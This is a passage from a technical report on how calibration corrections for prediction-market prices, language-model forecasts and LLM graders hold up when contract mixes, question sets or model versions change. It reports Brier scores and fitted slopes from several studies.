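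The choice of weighting can reverse the sign of the measured return. On Polymarket, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.4% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted every dollar equally, though the uncertainty around that figure included zero. They lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, and gained 4.1% when every event did. Some events have a single contract and others have dozens, such as an election with a contract for each candidate, and longshot returns tended to be worse in events with many contracts. A platform that began to list more contracts per event would therefore appear more biased, even if its traders had not changed. A correction needs a weighting that matches its intended use, so a journalist who quotes one price per event should count events equally.

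Le's finer distinctions are less certain than one would expect from millions of trades, because thousands of trades in one contract share one outcome. Allowing for this made the standard errors about 50 times larger, and roughly half of the variation between the slopes was noise. The trade-size result for politics rests on only 850 events. Le checked the pattern by predicting the slope for one combination from the others, which worked fairly well, but did not fit a correction on early trades and test it on later ones. Le describes the stability of the patterns over time as an open question.

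### When sports contracts take over

Because the right correction differs by topic, a single correction for a whole exchange depends on what people are trading at the time. Suppose an analyst fits one to contracts priced at 70 cents a few days before closing, and 80% of them are political and 20% are about sports. With Le's slopes, the political contracts win 83% of the time and the sports contracts 71%, so the pooled correction turns 70% into about 81% (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 71).

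Then sports grow to 80% of the contracts. Traders in both topics behave as before, but 70-cent contracts now win only 73% of the time. The old correction is off by seven points, and the uncorrected price is off by three. The table gives the expected Brier scores.

| Mix of contracts | No correction | Old pooled correction | Refitted pooled correction | One correction per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
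| 80% politics, 20% sports | 0.168 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.154 |
| 50% politics, 50% sports | 0.182 | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| 20% politics, 80% sports | 0.196 | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.193 |

The old correction is out of date in the second row and harmful in the third. It becomes harmful when politics falls below about 36% of the contracts. Refitting it removes the harm, but the result is almost no better than the raw price, because one number can't suit both topics. Separate corrections for politics and sports stay correct throughout and need to be fitted only once.

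The shares in this example are invented, but Kalshi's own change was at least as large. It had no sports contracts before 2025, and by the end of that year sports made up two thirds of all trades since 2021, while politics made up about 8%.

Splitting by topic doesn't fully solve the problem, because the mix within a topic can change too. One to three hours before closing, Le's slope for politics was only 0.93, as if political prices had suddenly become slightly too extreme. But the slope was 1.08 for contracts about the Trump administration, which made up 63% of political trades in that window, and 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College. It was below zero for a small group of contracts about the Biden administration, which traders probably neglected as the government changed hands. The subjects of political contracts change with every election, so the correction for politics is also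 an average over a changing mix.

### The end of a game and bets on several games

In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of American basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from March to May 2026. Prices matched winning frequencies almost perfectly between four hours and half an hour before trading closed, but not in the last ten minutes, when the fitted slope was 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for hockey. Hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents in those ten minutes almost never paid out. This mismatch is not apparent from Le's sports slope of 1.10 for the last hour.

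Moshrefi suggests that people who hold losing bets overpay for the opposite side as insurance. A simpler possibility is that the pattern comes from grouping trades by how long before the close they took place. Trading closes when the game ends, and nobody knows beforehand exactly when that will be. Suppose a hockey team is a goal behind with five minutes left, and its contract costs 15 cents. If the team equalises, the game goes to overtime, and the trade may turn out to have taken place more than ten minutes before the close. The trades left in the ten-minute group then come mostly from games in which the team failed to equalise. Those contracts would almost never pay, even if 15 cents was exactly right at the time. Nobody could reliably apply this correction during a game, because they wouldn't know which trades belonged in the group.

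Kalshi also sells parlays, contracts that pay only if several events, called legs, all happen. If the legs are independent, the fair price is the product of their prices, so eight legs at 80 cents each are worth about 17 cents. Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 parlays on separate games with the prices of their legs, using only legs from the well-calibrated period. Parlays with two to four legs sold for about the fair price. The typical overcharge was 1% with five legs, 7% with eight and 31% with eleven, though very few parlays had that many.

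An accurate correction for single contracts would leave prices in this period unchanged, so it would miss the overcharge on parlays. Parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. They need a lower intercept, whereas the usual favourite–longshot correction raises the slope. These win rates are harder to trust than the price comparison, however. A 30-cent parlay usually has few legs, and parlays with few legs were fairly priced, so they should have won about 30% of the time. The sample covers 15 days, and many parlays must have depended on the same games, so a few surprising results could account for the gap. Moshrefi fitted these curves to all the available trades and left later work to test whether a correction would improve forecasts of new games.

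### Old corrections on later trades

Page and Clemen tested their correction on later contracts, but measured profit rather than forecast accuracy. They fitted a calibration curve to Intrade contracts that opened between August 2002 and mid-January 2005, then used it to trade contracts that opened over the following two years. The curve suggested buying above 61 cents and between 8 and 10 cents, and selling at all other prices. This earned an average of 5.25%. A simpler rule, buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below, earned 9.55%. The favourite–longshot bias had persisted into the second period, but the finer details of the curve were probably due to chance. These returns don't account for how long the money was tied up, and a trader who wanted 25% a year would have gained nothing from either rule.

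For Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues did not test a correction on later trades, but they did fit their regression separately for each year:

winning frequency − price = α + ψ × price

With prices in cents, α was −1.8 and ψ was 0.048 in 2024. In the first four months of 2025, α was −1.9 and ψ was 0.021. The table shows the percentage of Yes contracts that won at three prices, based on each year's line.

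| Year | Yes at 5 cents | Yes at 50 cents | Yes at 95 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.6% | 50.4% | 97.2% |
| 2022 | 3.5% | 49.6% | 95.6% |
| 2023 | 3.6% | 50.3% | 96.9% |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 50.6% | 97.8% |
| 2025 (to April) | 3.3% | 49.2% | 95.1% |

Correcting each year's prices with the previous year's line would have reduced the error for 5-cent contracts from 1.4–1.7 points to at most 0.2 points in every year. For 95-cent contracts, it would have made the forecasts more accurate in 2023 and 2024 but less accurate in 2022 and 2025. In 2025 it would have changed an almost perfect 95% to 97.8%.

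Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence here that the bias was weakening. But ψ had been almost as low in 2022 and then doubled within two years, and its fall in 2025 is only about twice its standard error. Sports contracts also arrived in 2025, so the mix of contracts had changed as well.

In the 2025 figures, cheap Yes contracts were too expensive, but cheap No contracts were fairly priced (a No contract at 5 cents is the opposite side of a Yes contract at 95 cents). *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found a similar tilt in 41.6 million trades, with traders betting too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. A correction that treats Yes and No alike can't fix this. The correction needs an intercept as well as a slope, and it must account for which side the quoted price belongs to.

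*Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) contains the only test of a correction's effect on forecast scores. The paper examines bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Each event has 7 to 11 contracts, usually one for each narrow temperature range, and exactly one of them wins. From December 2025 to May 2026, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were far too expensive in the last 12 hours before the day's peak. Contracts in that price range six hours before the peak won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Cheap contracts were overpriced only a day or more before the peak, and by less than one percentage point.

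The error in the expensive contracts is the reverse of the favourite–longshot bias, and it is consistent with Le's low slopes for weather on Kalshi. A correction with a slope of 1.25, about right for the Intrade contracts, would raise the probability implied by an 85-cent temperature contract to 90%, when the right figure is nearer 75%.

Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve with seven parameters to the data up to May, used June to check their choices, and applied the curve to 310 events in July. The average log loss fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and the changes in the Brier score and a third measure were also too small to distinguish from chance. Some bias may still have remained in July, because they calculated a return of about 51% after fees from buying No against every contract priced between 75 and 95 cents in the last 12 hours. No won 20.7% of these 184 trades. The uncertainty range for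 the return is 2% to 103%, and the calculation leaves out the gap between buying and selling prices. The curve more likely gained so little because most temperature contracts were already close to calibrated, and the badly priced ones were too few to affect the score of a whole event.

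## Language models as forecasters: a correction carried to new models and new questions

The traders in a prediction market change a few at a time, but a company can switch all its forecasts to a new language model in a day. Developers who use language models as forecasters usually ask for a probability and then correct it with the same kinds of map that work for crowds and market prices. A new model or a new set of questions may need a different map, and even the direction of the correction differs from one system to another.

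### Too timid or too bold

The system in *AIA Forecaster* runs several copies of a model, each of which searches the news and makes its own forecast. A supervising copy then looks for disagreements, searches again and gives a final probability. The developers found that the forecasts were too close to 50%. In one example, OpenAI's o3 estimated that a swimming record that had stood for 14 years had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then allowed for a few small risks and ended at 97%. On 498 questions, the best slope in hindsight was 2.27, which turns 70% into 87%. For human superforecasters on the same questions, it was 1.72.

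*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports the opposite error in a test of five models on 300 questions from the Kalshi exchange. All the questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.120, but its forecasts were too extreme at both ends. It gave 20 events a chance of 90% or more, averaging 95%, and 70% of them happened. It gave 36 events a chance below 10%, averaging 5%, and 19% of them happened.

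Nel reports the average forecast and the observed frequency for each of ten groups. A Platt scaling fitted to those ten points has a slope of about 0.48 (standard error 0.09) and an intercept of about −0.28. The table compares this map with the one from *AIA Forecaster* and the one for the deliberating agents in the first section.

| System | Slope | Intercept | 5% becomes | 70% becomes | 95% becomes |
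|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 2.27 | 0 | 0.1% | 87% | 99.9% |
| Deliberating agents | 0.56 | −0.51 | 10% | 49% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on Kalshi questions | 0.48 | −0.28 | 15% | 53% | 76% |

Applying the first system's correction to the third would make its forecasts much worse. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227. If all the forecasts in a group equal the group's average, the slope of 1.73 that *AIA Forecaster* uses in practice would raise the score to about 0.247. That is worse than the 0.240 from always forecasting 40%, the share of events that happened. The map fitted in hindsight would lower the score to about 0.215.

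The other four models look far worse in Nel's results, probably in part because of a misunderstanding. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the chance that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions but gave only one number below 50%. It seems to have reported its confidence in its own answer instead, so its calibration error of 0.395 is a poor measure of its judgement. Read that way, its numbers averaged 80%, but 65% of its answers were right, so it was still overconfident. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "no" 204 times and gave 42 numbers below 50%, which suggests a similar misunderstanding on many questions.

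This matters for anyone who fits a correction map without reading the answers. When GPT-5.2 gave a number of 90% or more, the outcome was "yes" only 34% of the time, so a map fitted to its answers would lower those numbers to 34%. If the next version followed the instruction correctly, the same map would do this to a sound forecast of 96%.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) also found overconfidence in a larger test, which asked seven models for probabilities without giving them any news. It is hard to establish why the AIA system was underconfident instead, because it differed from the others in its model, its questions and its access to news. It also combined several forecasts, and an average of forecasts tends to be underconfident. But averaging alone is not enough to reverse the error, since the calibration error fell only from 0.111 to 0.097 when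 Dai and colleagues averaged ten answers from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The swimming example also shows o3 hedging within a single forecast, before any averaging.

### How training changes the error

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give useful answers, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks.

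The first stage tends to produce good calibration as a by-product, according to Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to a certain kind of question, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its log loss, the penalty used in training, just by moving some probability to other answers. Long training should remove errors that are so easy to fix. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such easy improvements remain. It is an assumption that real training finds them all.

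Training a model with rewards for preferred answers gives no such guarantee. Rewarding the best answer pushes the model toward giving it every time, even if that answer is right only 60% of the time.

To test this, the researchers asked each model the same question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on four families of models, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

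One comparison isolates the training step by using three models with the same base, Mistral-7B. The base model itself was fairly well calibrated, and so was the second model, which developers had trained on example answers using the same log loss as in the first stage. The third, which they had then trained on pairs of answers in which one was preferred, was badly calibrated. A correction map fitted to the second model would have been out of date for the third, although the two were the same size and shared much of their training.

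Step-by-step reasoning can reverse the direction of the error. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 attempts. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on harder competition problems, so no single slope would have corrected them on both.

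These experiments measure how often a model repeats an answer, not the probability it states for a future event. A model can answer consistently and still state a probability of 60%. Given these results, it is unsurprising that two forecasting systems err in opposite directions, and there is reason to distrust an old correction whenever the developer changes the post-training.

### A map from another set of questions

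The first section described a test from *AIA Forecaster* in which Platt scaling kept only about half of its gain when the developers fitted it on a different collection of questions. They also tested two other fitted corrections, isotonic regression and a straight line on the probabilities. They fitted each of the three on the target set, leaving out the question to be corrected, and again on a separate collection that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. They also tried Platt scaling with the fixed slope of √3 that theorists derived for crowds, which needs no fitting. Without any correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

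| Correction | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on the other collection | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 | 52% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | 14% |
| Straight line on the probabilities | 0.1119 | 0.1125 | 71% |
| Platt scaling with a fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 (not fitted) | 0.1076 (not fitted) | 93% of the gain from fitted Platt scaling |

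Isotonic regression lost almost all of its gain, probably because it had fitted details of one question set that did not carry over to the other. Among the fitted corrections, the straight line kept the largest share of its gain, but that gain was small to begin with. The fixed slope did nearly as well as a slope fitted on the question set being corrected, and clearly better than one fitted on the other set.

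These percentages are rough. If every forecast had been 70%, chance in the outcomes would have made the measured gain on 498 questions vary by about 0.004, more than half of the largest gain in the table. Many real forecasts are near 0% or 100%, which reduces this variation, and chance affects two corrections of the same forecasts in mostly the same way. Even so, the difference between 0.1071 and 0.1076 is far too small to be meaningful, and the 52% could easily have been 30% or 80%.

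Probably only the questions changed between the two sets, because the developers used o3 unless they specified another model, and they specified none for this test. The questions changed a lot. Halawi and colleagues collected theirs from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, but only 76 of the 498 target questions came from prediction markets. The rest came from sources that track statistics such as bond indices and chess ratings.

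The older collection dates from early 2024, and *AIA Forecaster* gives the end of o3's training data as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another. If o3 made the forecasts on the older questions, its training data may have included many of the answers. A model that saw an outcome in training but still gives a cautious probability is right more often than that probability implies, so the fitted slope is too steep for questions whose outcomes are not yet known.

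### Later questions, then another exchange

Dai and colleagues tested whether a correction keeps working over time when the model stays the same. They collected 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and fitted correction maps on the 1,917 that resolved between April and July 2025. They then applied the maps to 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, and to 3,208 Kalshi questions that resolved after August 2025. Their version of Platt scaling multiplies the probability instead of its log-odds, so its curve differs slightly from the one in the earlier examples.

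The table gives the Brier score, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Model and test questions | No correction | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.146 (0.104) | 0.129 (0.034) | 0.129 (0.038) |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.158 (0.111) | 0.142 (0.079) | 0.137 (0.040) |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.238 (0.097) | 0.251 (0.148) | 0.244 (0.141) |
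| Qwen3-8B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.185 (0.164) | 0.151 (0.094) | 0.141 (0.054) |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.258 (0.116) | 0.258 (0.146) | 0.258 (0.152) |

The maps were still very useful up to six months later on the platforms where the researchers had fitted them. On Kalshi, however, they increased both models' calibration error and also worsened Qwen3-32B's Brier score. The models were the same and the period was almost the same, so the difference in questions must be the cause.

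The most likely explanation is the share of questions that resolve "yes". In the Metaculus and Polymarket test set, 83% resolved "no", so forecasting 17% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.141. Qwen3-32B scored 0.158 without correction and 0.142 with Platt scaling. Platt scaling made the model about as accurate as that constant forecast, so most of what the correction captured was probably that "no" is the usual answer.

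Kalshi questions are more evenly divided. In Nel's full collection of 1,531 questions from that exchange, 42% ended in "yes". If only the share of "yes" outcomes changes, and the model's forecasts separate the two kinds of event as they did before, there is an exact rule for how the intercept should change:

new intercept = old intercept + log-odds of the new share − log-odds of the old share

The log-odds of 17% are −1.59 and those of 42% are −0.32, so the old intercept is too low by about 1.26, enough to turn a correct forecast of 50% into 22%. By the same rule, an analyst who moves to a new exchange can estimate its share of "yes" outcomes to within about five points from just 100 resolved questions, then shift the intercept and keep the slope. This is only a partial fix if the new questions are also harder, as the Kalshi questions seem to have been. Qwen3-32B was on the right side of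 50% for 80% of the first test set but only 60% of the Kalshi questions.

A correction that takes account of the question transferred better. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model to return a corrected probability from the question and the raw forecast, using the outcomes of earlier questions and the spread of human forecasts on them. On Kalshi, this lowered Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.059 and its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.228. The small model can correct a forecast about share prices differently from one about an election, which a map based only on the raw probability can't do. Training it requires thousands of resolved questions with human forecasts.

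Training the forecaster itself doesn't remove the problem. Other researchers trained a version of Qwen3-32B on the outcomes of 5,120 questions written from news articles. Its calibration error was 0.046 on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, against 0.111 for the original model, but 0.159 on Kalshi, against 0.097. The training worked like a built-in correction map and, like the separate maps, failed on Kalshi. A trained version of the smaller Qwen3-8B kept a lower calibration error than its original on Kalshi, 0.093 against 0.116.

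### Models of the same date need different maps

Measuring how much the map depends on the model requires asking every model the same questions. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four models the same 675 cancer trials in October 2026 and asked for the chance that each trial would run to completion. Fezzi then corrected each model's forecasts with Platt scaling, fitting the map on one half of the trials and applying it to the other.

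The second comparison comes from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, which asked models to judge 6,000 biological hypotheses, half of them true, from experimental results. Its seven systems include three, named Ibis0, that the researchers trained from the open model Qwen3-30B by rewarding a low Brier score or penalising a high log loss. The maps were again fitted on one half of the data and used to correct the other.

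| Questions | Model | Brier score, no correction | Brier score, own map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer trials | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| Cancer trials | GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Cancer trials | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Cancer trials | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.148 |
| Biology | Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Biology | Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | 0.215 |
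| Biology | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Biology | Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Biology | Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Biology | Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Biology | Ibis0, as a classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 |

DeepSeek gained 0.075 from its map, while the other three models on the cancer trials gained 0.005 to 0.010. DeepSeek gained more because it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its map needs a very low slope to make those answers more moderate. If 85% of the trials that DeepSeek rates at 100 were completed, the slope would be about 0.33 with an intercept of 0, since Fezzi's method treats 100 as 99.5%. The same slope would turn a 90% forecast from Claude into 67%, although Claude's forecasts need only a mild correction.

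On the biology questions, a fitted map improved the scores of the four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of the three trained models by at most 0.007. The untrained models needed a strong correction mostly because their probabilities were too low overall. Telling them that half of the hypotheses were true improved their calibration slightly but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

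In the biology study, the researchers also trained the classifier on two of their three kinds of hypothesis and tested it on the third. Its probabilities stayed on the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses. This looks more encouraging than the Kalshi result, but the researchers had balanced all three sets so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true. That removed any change in the share of "yes" answers, which is probably what hurt the results on Kalshi.

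The two groups of results don't show whether a new model generation needs less correction. Claude Opus 5 gained 0.077 from correction on biology and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 0.010 on cancer trials, but the tasks have little in common, and the models had already learned the outcomes of many of the trials.

### Questions the model already knows

A weather service can run a new model on past weather and have a correction ready on the model's first day of use. Similarly, a new version of a language model could be tested on last year's questions. This would take little effort or money, but the answers may be in the new version's training data.

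Fezzi measured how much the models had memorized by giving them each trial's design, without its title or registry number, and asking them to identify the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the 675 trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. When the models named a definite outcome from memory, they were right 72 to 87% of the time.

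Their forecasts were much worse on trials that ended after their training data did. Fezzi found 136 such trials for GPT-5.5. The chance that GPT-5.5 gave a completed trial a higher forecast than a stopped one was 0.65 for these trials and 0.84 for older ones. Claude's figure fell from 0.90 to 0.72 on the same 136 trials, although its training data ended six months later and could have covered two thirds of them. Part of the drop may be because the later trials were harder to forecast, since they were still running in late 2025 and many stopped for business reasons that could not be predicted from their design.

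Searching the web can leak answers as well. When the AIA system's developers tried OpenAI's open model OSS-120b, it at first seemed to beat every other model, with a Brier score of 0.108 on questions from a prediction market. They then found that 17% of its news searches had returned information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

This kind of record is worse for a correction map than too little data, because it biases the slope. Suppose a model, drawing on memory, gives 80% to a group of old events, 95% of which happened. The fitted slope is then 2.1. On new questions the model has no memory to help it, and its 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. The map turns them into 95% and raises the expected Brier score from 0.160 to about 0.183. If the model instead states remembered outcomes with near certainty, the fitted slope will be closer to 1, and the analyst will miss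 overconfidence about future events, so the corrected forecasts will also be too extreme.

An analyst therefore has to fit the map on questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, and there may be few of these. Claude Opus 5.5's training data ended in June 2026. By October, 43 of the trials that Fezzi could use had ended after that date, and only 9 of those had been stopped, far too few to fit even a slope and an intercept reliably. General questions accumulate faster. Dai and colleagues found 1,614 on two platforms in six months, after leaving out the less popular ones and most questions about sport, weather and cryptocurrency.

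### From one version to the next

The most direct test of an old map on a new version would apply the map fitted to one version, unchanged, to its successor's forecasts of new events. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, put the same resolved Polymarket questions to successive versions of Claude, but did not fit any maps. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. The table gives Brier scores on questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 on. Always forecasting the average frequency would have scored about 0.216 on these questions.

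| Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 1,500; 1,152 for Sonnet 4.6) | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| Cryptocurrency (178) | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.170 |
| Weather (115) | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.166 |
| Politics (64) | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| Geopolitics (34) | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.147 | 0.138 |

The newer versions were not better. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on questions that both answered, a small but statistically significant difference. The change between the Sonnet versions could be due to chance. According to the dates Li and colleagues list, the newer versions' training data extended past the start of the test period, so they may even have known some of the answers.

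The overall score changed little between Opus 4.1 and 4.6, but geopolitics went from the older version's best topic to the newer version's worst. The true change is probably smaller, because a few confident mistakes among 34 questions could produce most of that gap, and geopolitics is the most striking of nine topics. Still, the reversal is a reason for caution about fitting a separate map for each topic, as seemed wise for prediction markets. Topic maps need more data than a single map, and they may also fail sooner when the model changes.

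Even if two versions of a model have similar Brier scores, a correction fitted to the older version may not fit the newer one. The newer version could be better at separating events that happen from those that don't but worse calibrated, and the two effects could cancel out in the score.

The Ibis0 models show how badly an old correction can fit a new model. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its probabilities for the biology hypotheses were off by 27 points on average and generally too low. Since half of the hypotheses were true, its average forecast must have been around 23%. A correction that raises 23% to 50% adds about 1.2 to the log-odds. After training, the corresponding Ibis0 model was off by only 3 points. The old correction would turn its correct forecasts of 50% into 77%, adding about 0.07 to the expected Brier score. That would cancel most of the improvement from training,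 which had lowered the score from 0.297 to 0.207.

This is an extreme case, because the researchers trained Ibis0 specifically to state accurate probabilities. An ordinary update may change the calibration much less. But the more a developer improves a model's calibration, the more a user will worsen the new model's forecasts by keeping the old map.

Users may not know that a model has been replaced by a new version. Fezzi collected the cancer forecasts on 8 October 2026 and again between 12 and 16 October, requesting Gemini 3.5 Flash both times. By the second collection, Google was answering those requests with the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. The chance that Gemini had given a completed trial a higher forecast than a stopped one rose from 0.815 to 0.868. For Claude and GPT-5.5, which had not changed, this figure moved by less than 0.01, even though Fezzi had also edited the prompt slightly.

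Comparing the individual forecasts would not have exposed the switch. Gemini's two sets had a correlation of 0.80, well below Claude's 0.96, but DeepSeek's had a correlation of only 0.67 with no reported change of version. When Fezzi repeated the same prompt six times on 150 trials, DeepSeek's answers jumped between 0 and 100 for about a fifth of the trials. With a model that noisy, a user would have to measure how much its forecasts vary from run to run before concluding anything from a difference between two dates.

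## Language models as graders: the same items scored by successive versions

Companies and researchers use language models to grade essays, rate search results and review other models' answers. Like forecasts, the grades have regular errors, and users correct them with the same kind of map, fitted on items that people have also graded. A new version of the model can put that map out of date. This is easier to study in graders than in forecasters because researchers can give the same essays to the old and new versions. Any difference beyond the noise between repeated runs then comes from the model and not from the essays.

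### Three ways a grader can change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) treats a grader as a measuring instrument that can go wrong in three ways when its version changes. The scores in this table are invented.

| Proposal | Old version | New version: all scores shift | New version: items change order | New version: scores bunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
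| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

If the new version scores every proposal one point lower, a user who accepted proposals scoring 6 or more can recalibrate by lowering the cut-off to 5 and make the same decisions as before. If proposals A and B swap places, a user with room for only one now picks B, and rescaling the scores can't restore the old order. The user has to rescore every proposal with the new version or keep using the old version. If the new version gives every proposal a 7, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the user should not deploy it.

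Zhang and Yang looked for these changes in three pairs of open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone keep an old version unchanged. The pairs were Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Google's Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The models scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026, whose soundness human reviewers had already scored. The researchers set aside 48 proposals (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) as an anchor set, a fixed group of items that both versions score so that a user can see what changed. They used the other 300 to check whether the anchors were representative.

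The table gives the average shift, in standard deviations of the scores, and a rank correlation. The rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Upgrade | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the other proposals | Rank correlation, old with new | Rank correlation, two runs of one version (old; new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
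| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70; 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70; 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34; 0.76 |

Many people who plan around these systems assume that newer models grade more harshly. Two of the three upgrades went the other way.

Qwen comes closest to a uniform shift in scores. The new version was more lenient than the old one by 0.23 on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.37 on the middle third and 0.41 on the best third. The two versions' rankings of the proposals differed only slightly more than rankings from two runs of the same version.

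Gemma's average shift of 0.11 could be zero, but the new version separated weak proposals from strong ones much more than the old version, which had given them similar marks. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. This was probably an improvement, because its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five graders.

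Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It had evidently processed the text, since its written comments were specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed separated clean anchors from flawed ones better than its predecessor's lists did. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old version's 0.94. When the researchers asked the same model to review 48 pieces of Python code, it used its scale normally, though it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the old version. An audit on one task is therefore weak evidence about how a model scores another.

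The new versions might simply have known more. The new Qwen correctly identified 29% of the proposals it was tested on, and the old one 12%. Zhang and Yang tested this explanation by giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts of similar length narrowed it at least as much. But the lists covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so the test doesn't show how an expert's notes would have affected the gap.

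### Why a map can't undo a swap

A correction map takes only the old score as input. Suppose a grader rates originality and evidence out of 10 and takes a weighted average. The old version weights originality at 0.7 and evidence at 0.3, and the new version reverses the weights.

| Proposal | Originality | Evidence | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
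| C | 8 | 1 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

A was ahead of B on the old scores and is now behind it. A rising map from old scores to new ones would keep A ahead, and a falling map would wrongly put A behind C as well. No map can fit both B and C, because both scored 5.9 before and now score 7.1 and 3.1. Zhang and Yang prove that some pairs must swap whenever the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones and the items vary enough.

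They also tested maps on real scores. The simplest had two numbers:

new score = γ × old score + δ

The researchers fitted the linear correction on 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen it overshot, turning a gap of 0.18 standard deviations in one direction into 0.20 in the other. For Gemma the fitted slope was 2.5 and the intercept −11.67, which turns an 8 into 8.3 and a 4 into −1.7. The old Gemma had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, so there was very little variation from which to estimate a slope.

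Better anchors helped only Qwen. With 80 randomly chosen ordinary proposals as anchors, the map typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but 25% of Gemma's. Removing the average gap hardly reduces the gaps on individual proposals. A straight line fitted on all 220 ordinary proposals reduced the spread of the differences between old and new scores from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. This matters less for Qwen, whose differences on single proposals were mostly noise that changed on a second run. Gemma's were largely the same both times, so they were real disagreements that the map could not correct.

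More flexible maps did no better. The next table gives the average error, in points, when a map fitted on 40 anchors predicts the new version's scores for the remaining proposals.

| Map | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (use the old score) | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Constant shift | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Straight line | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
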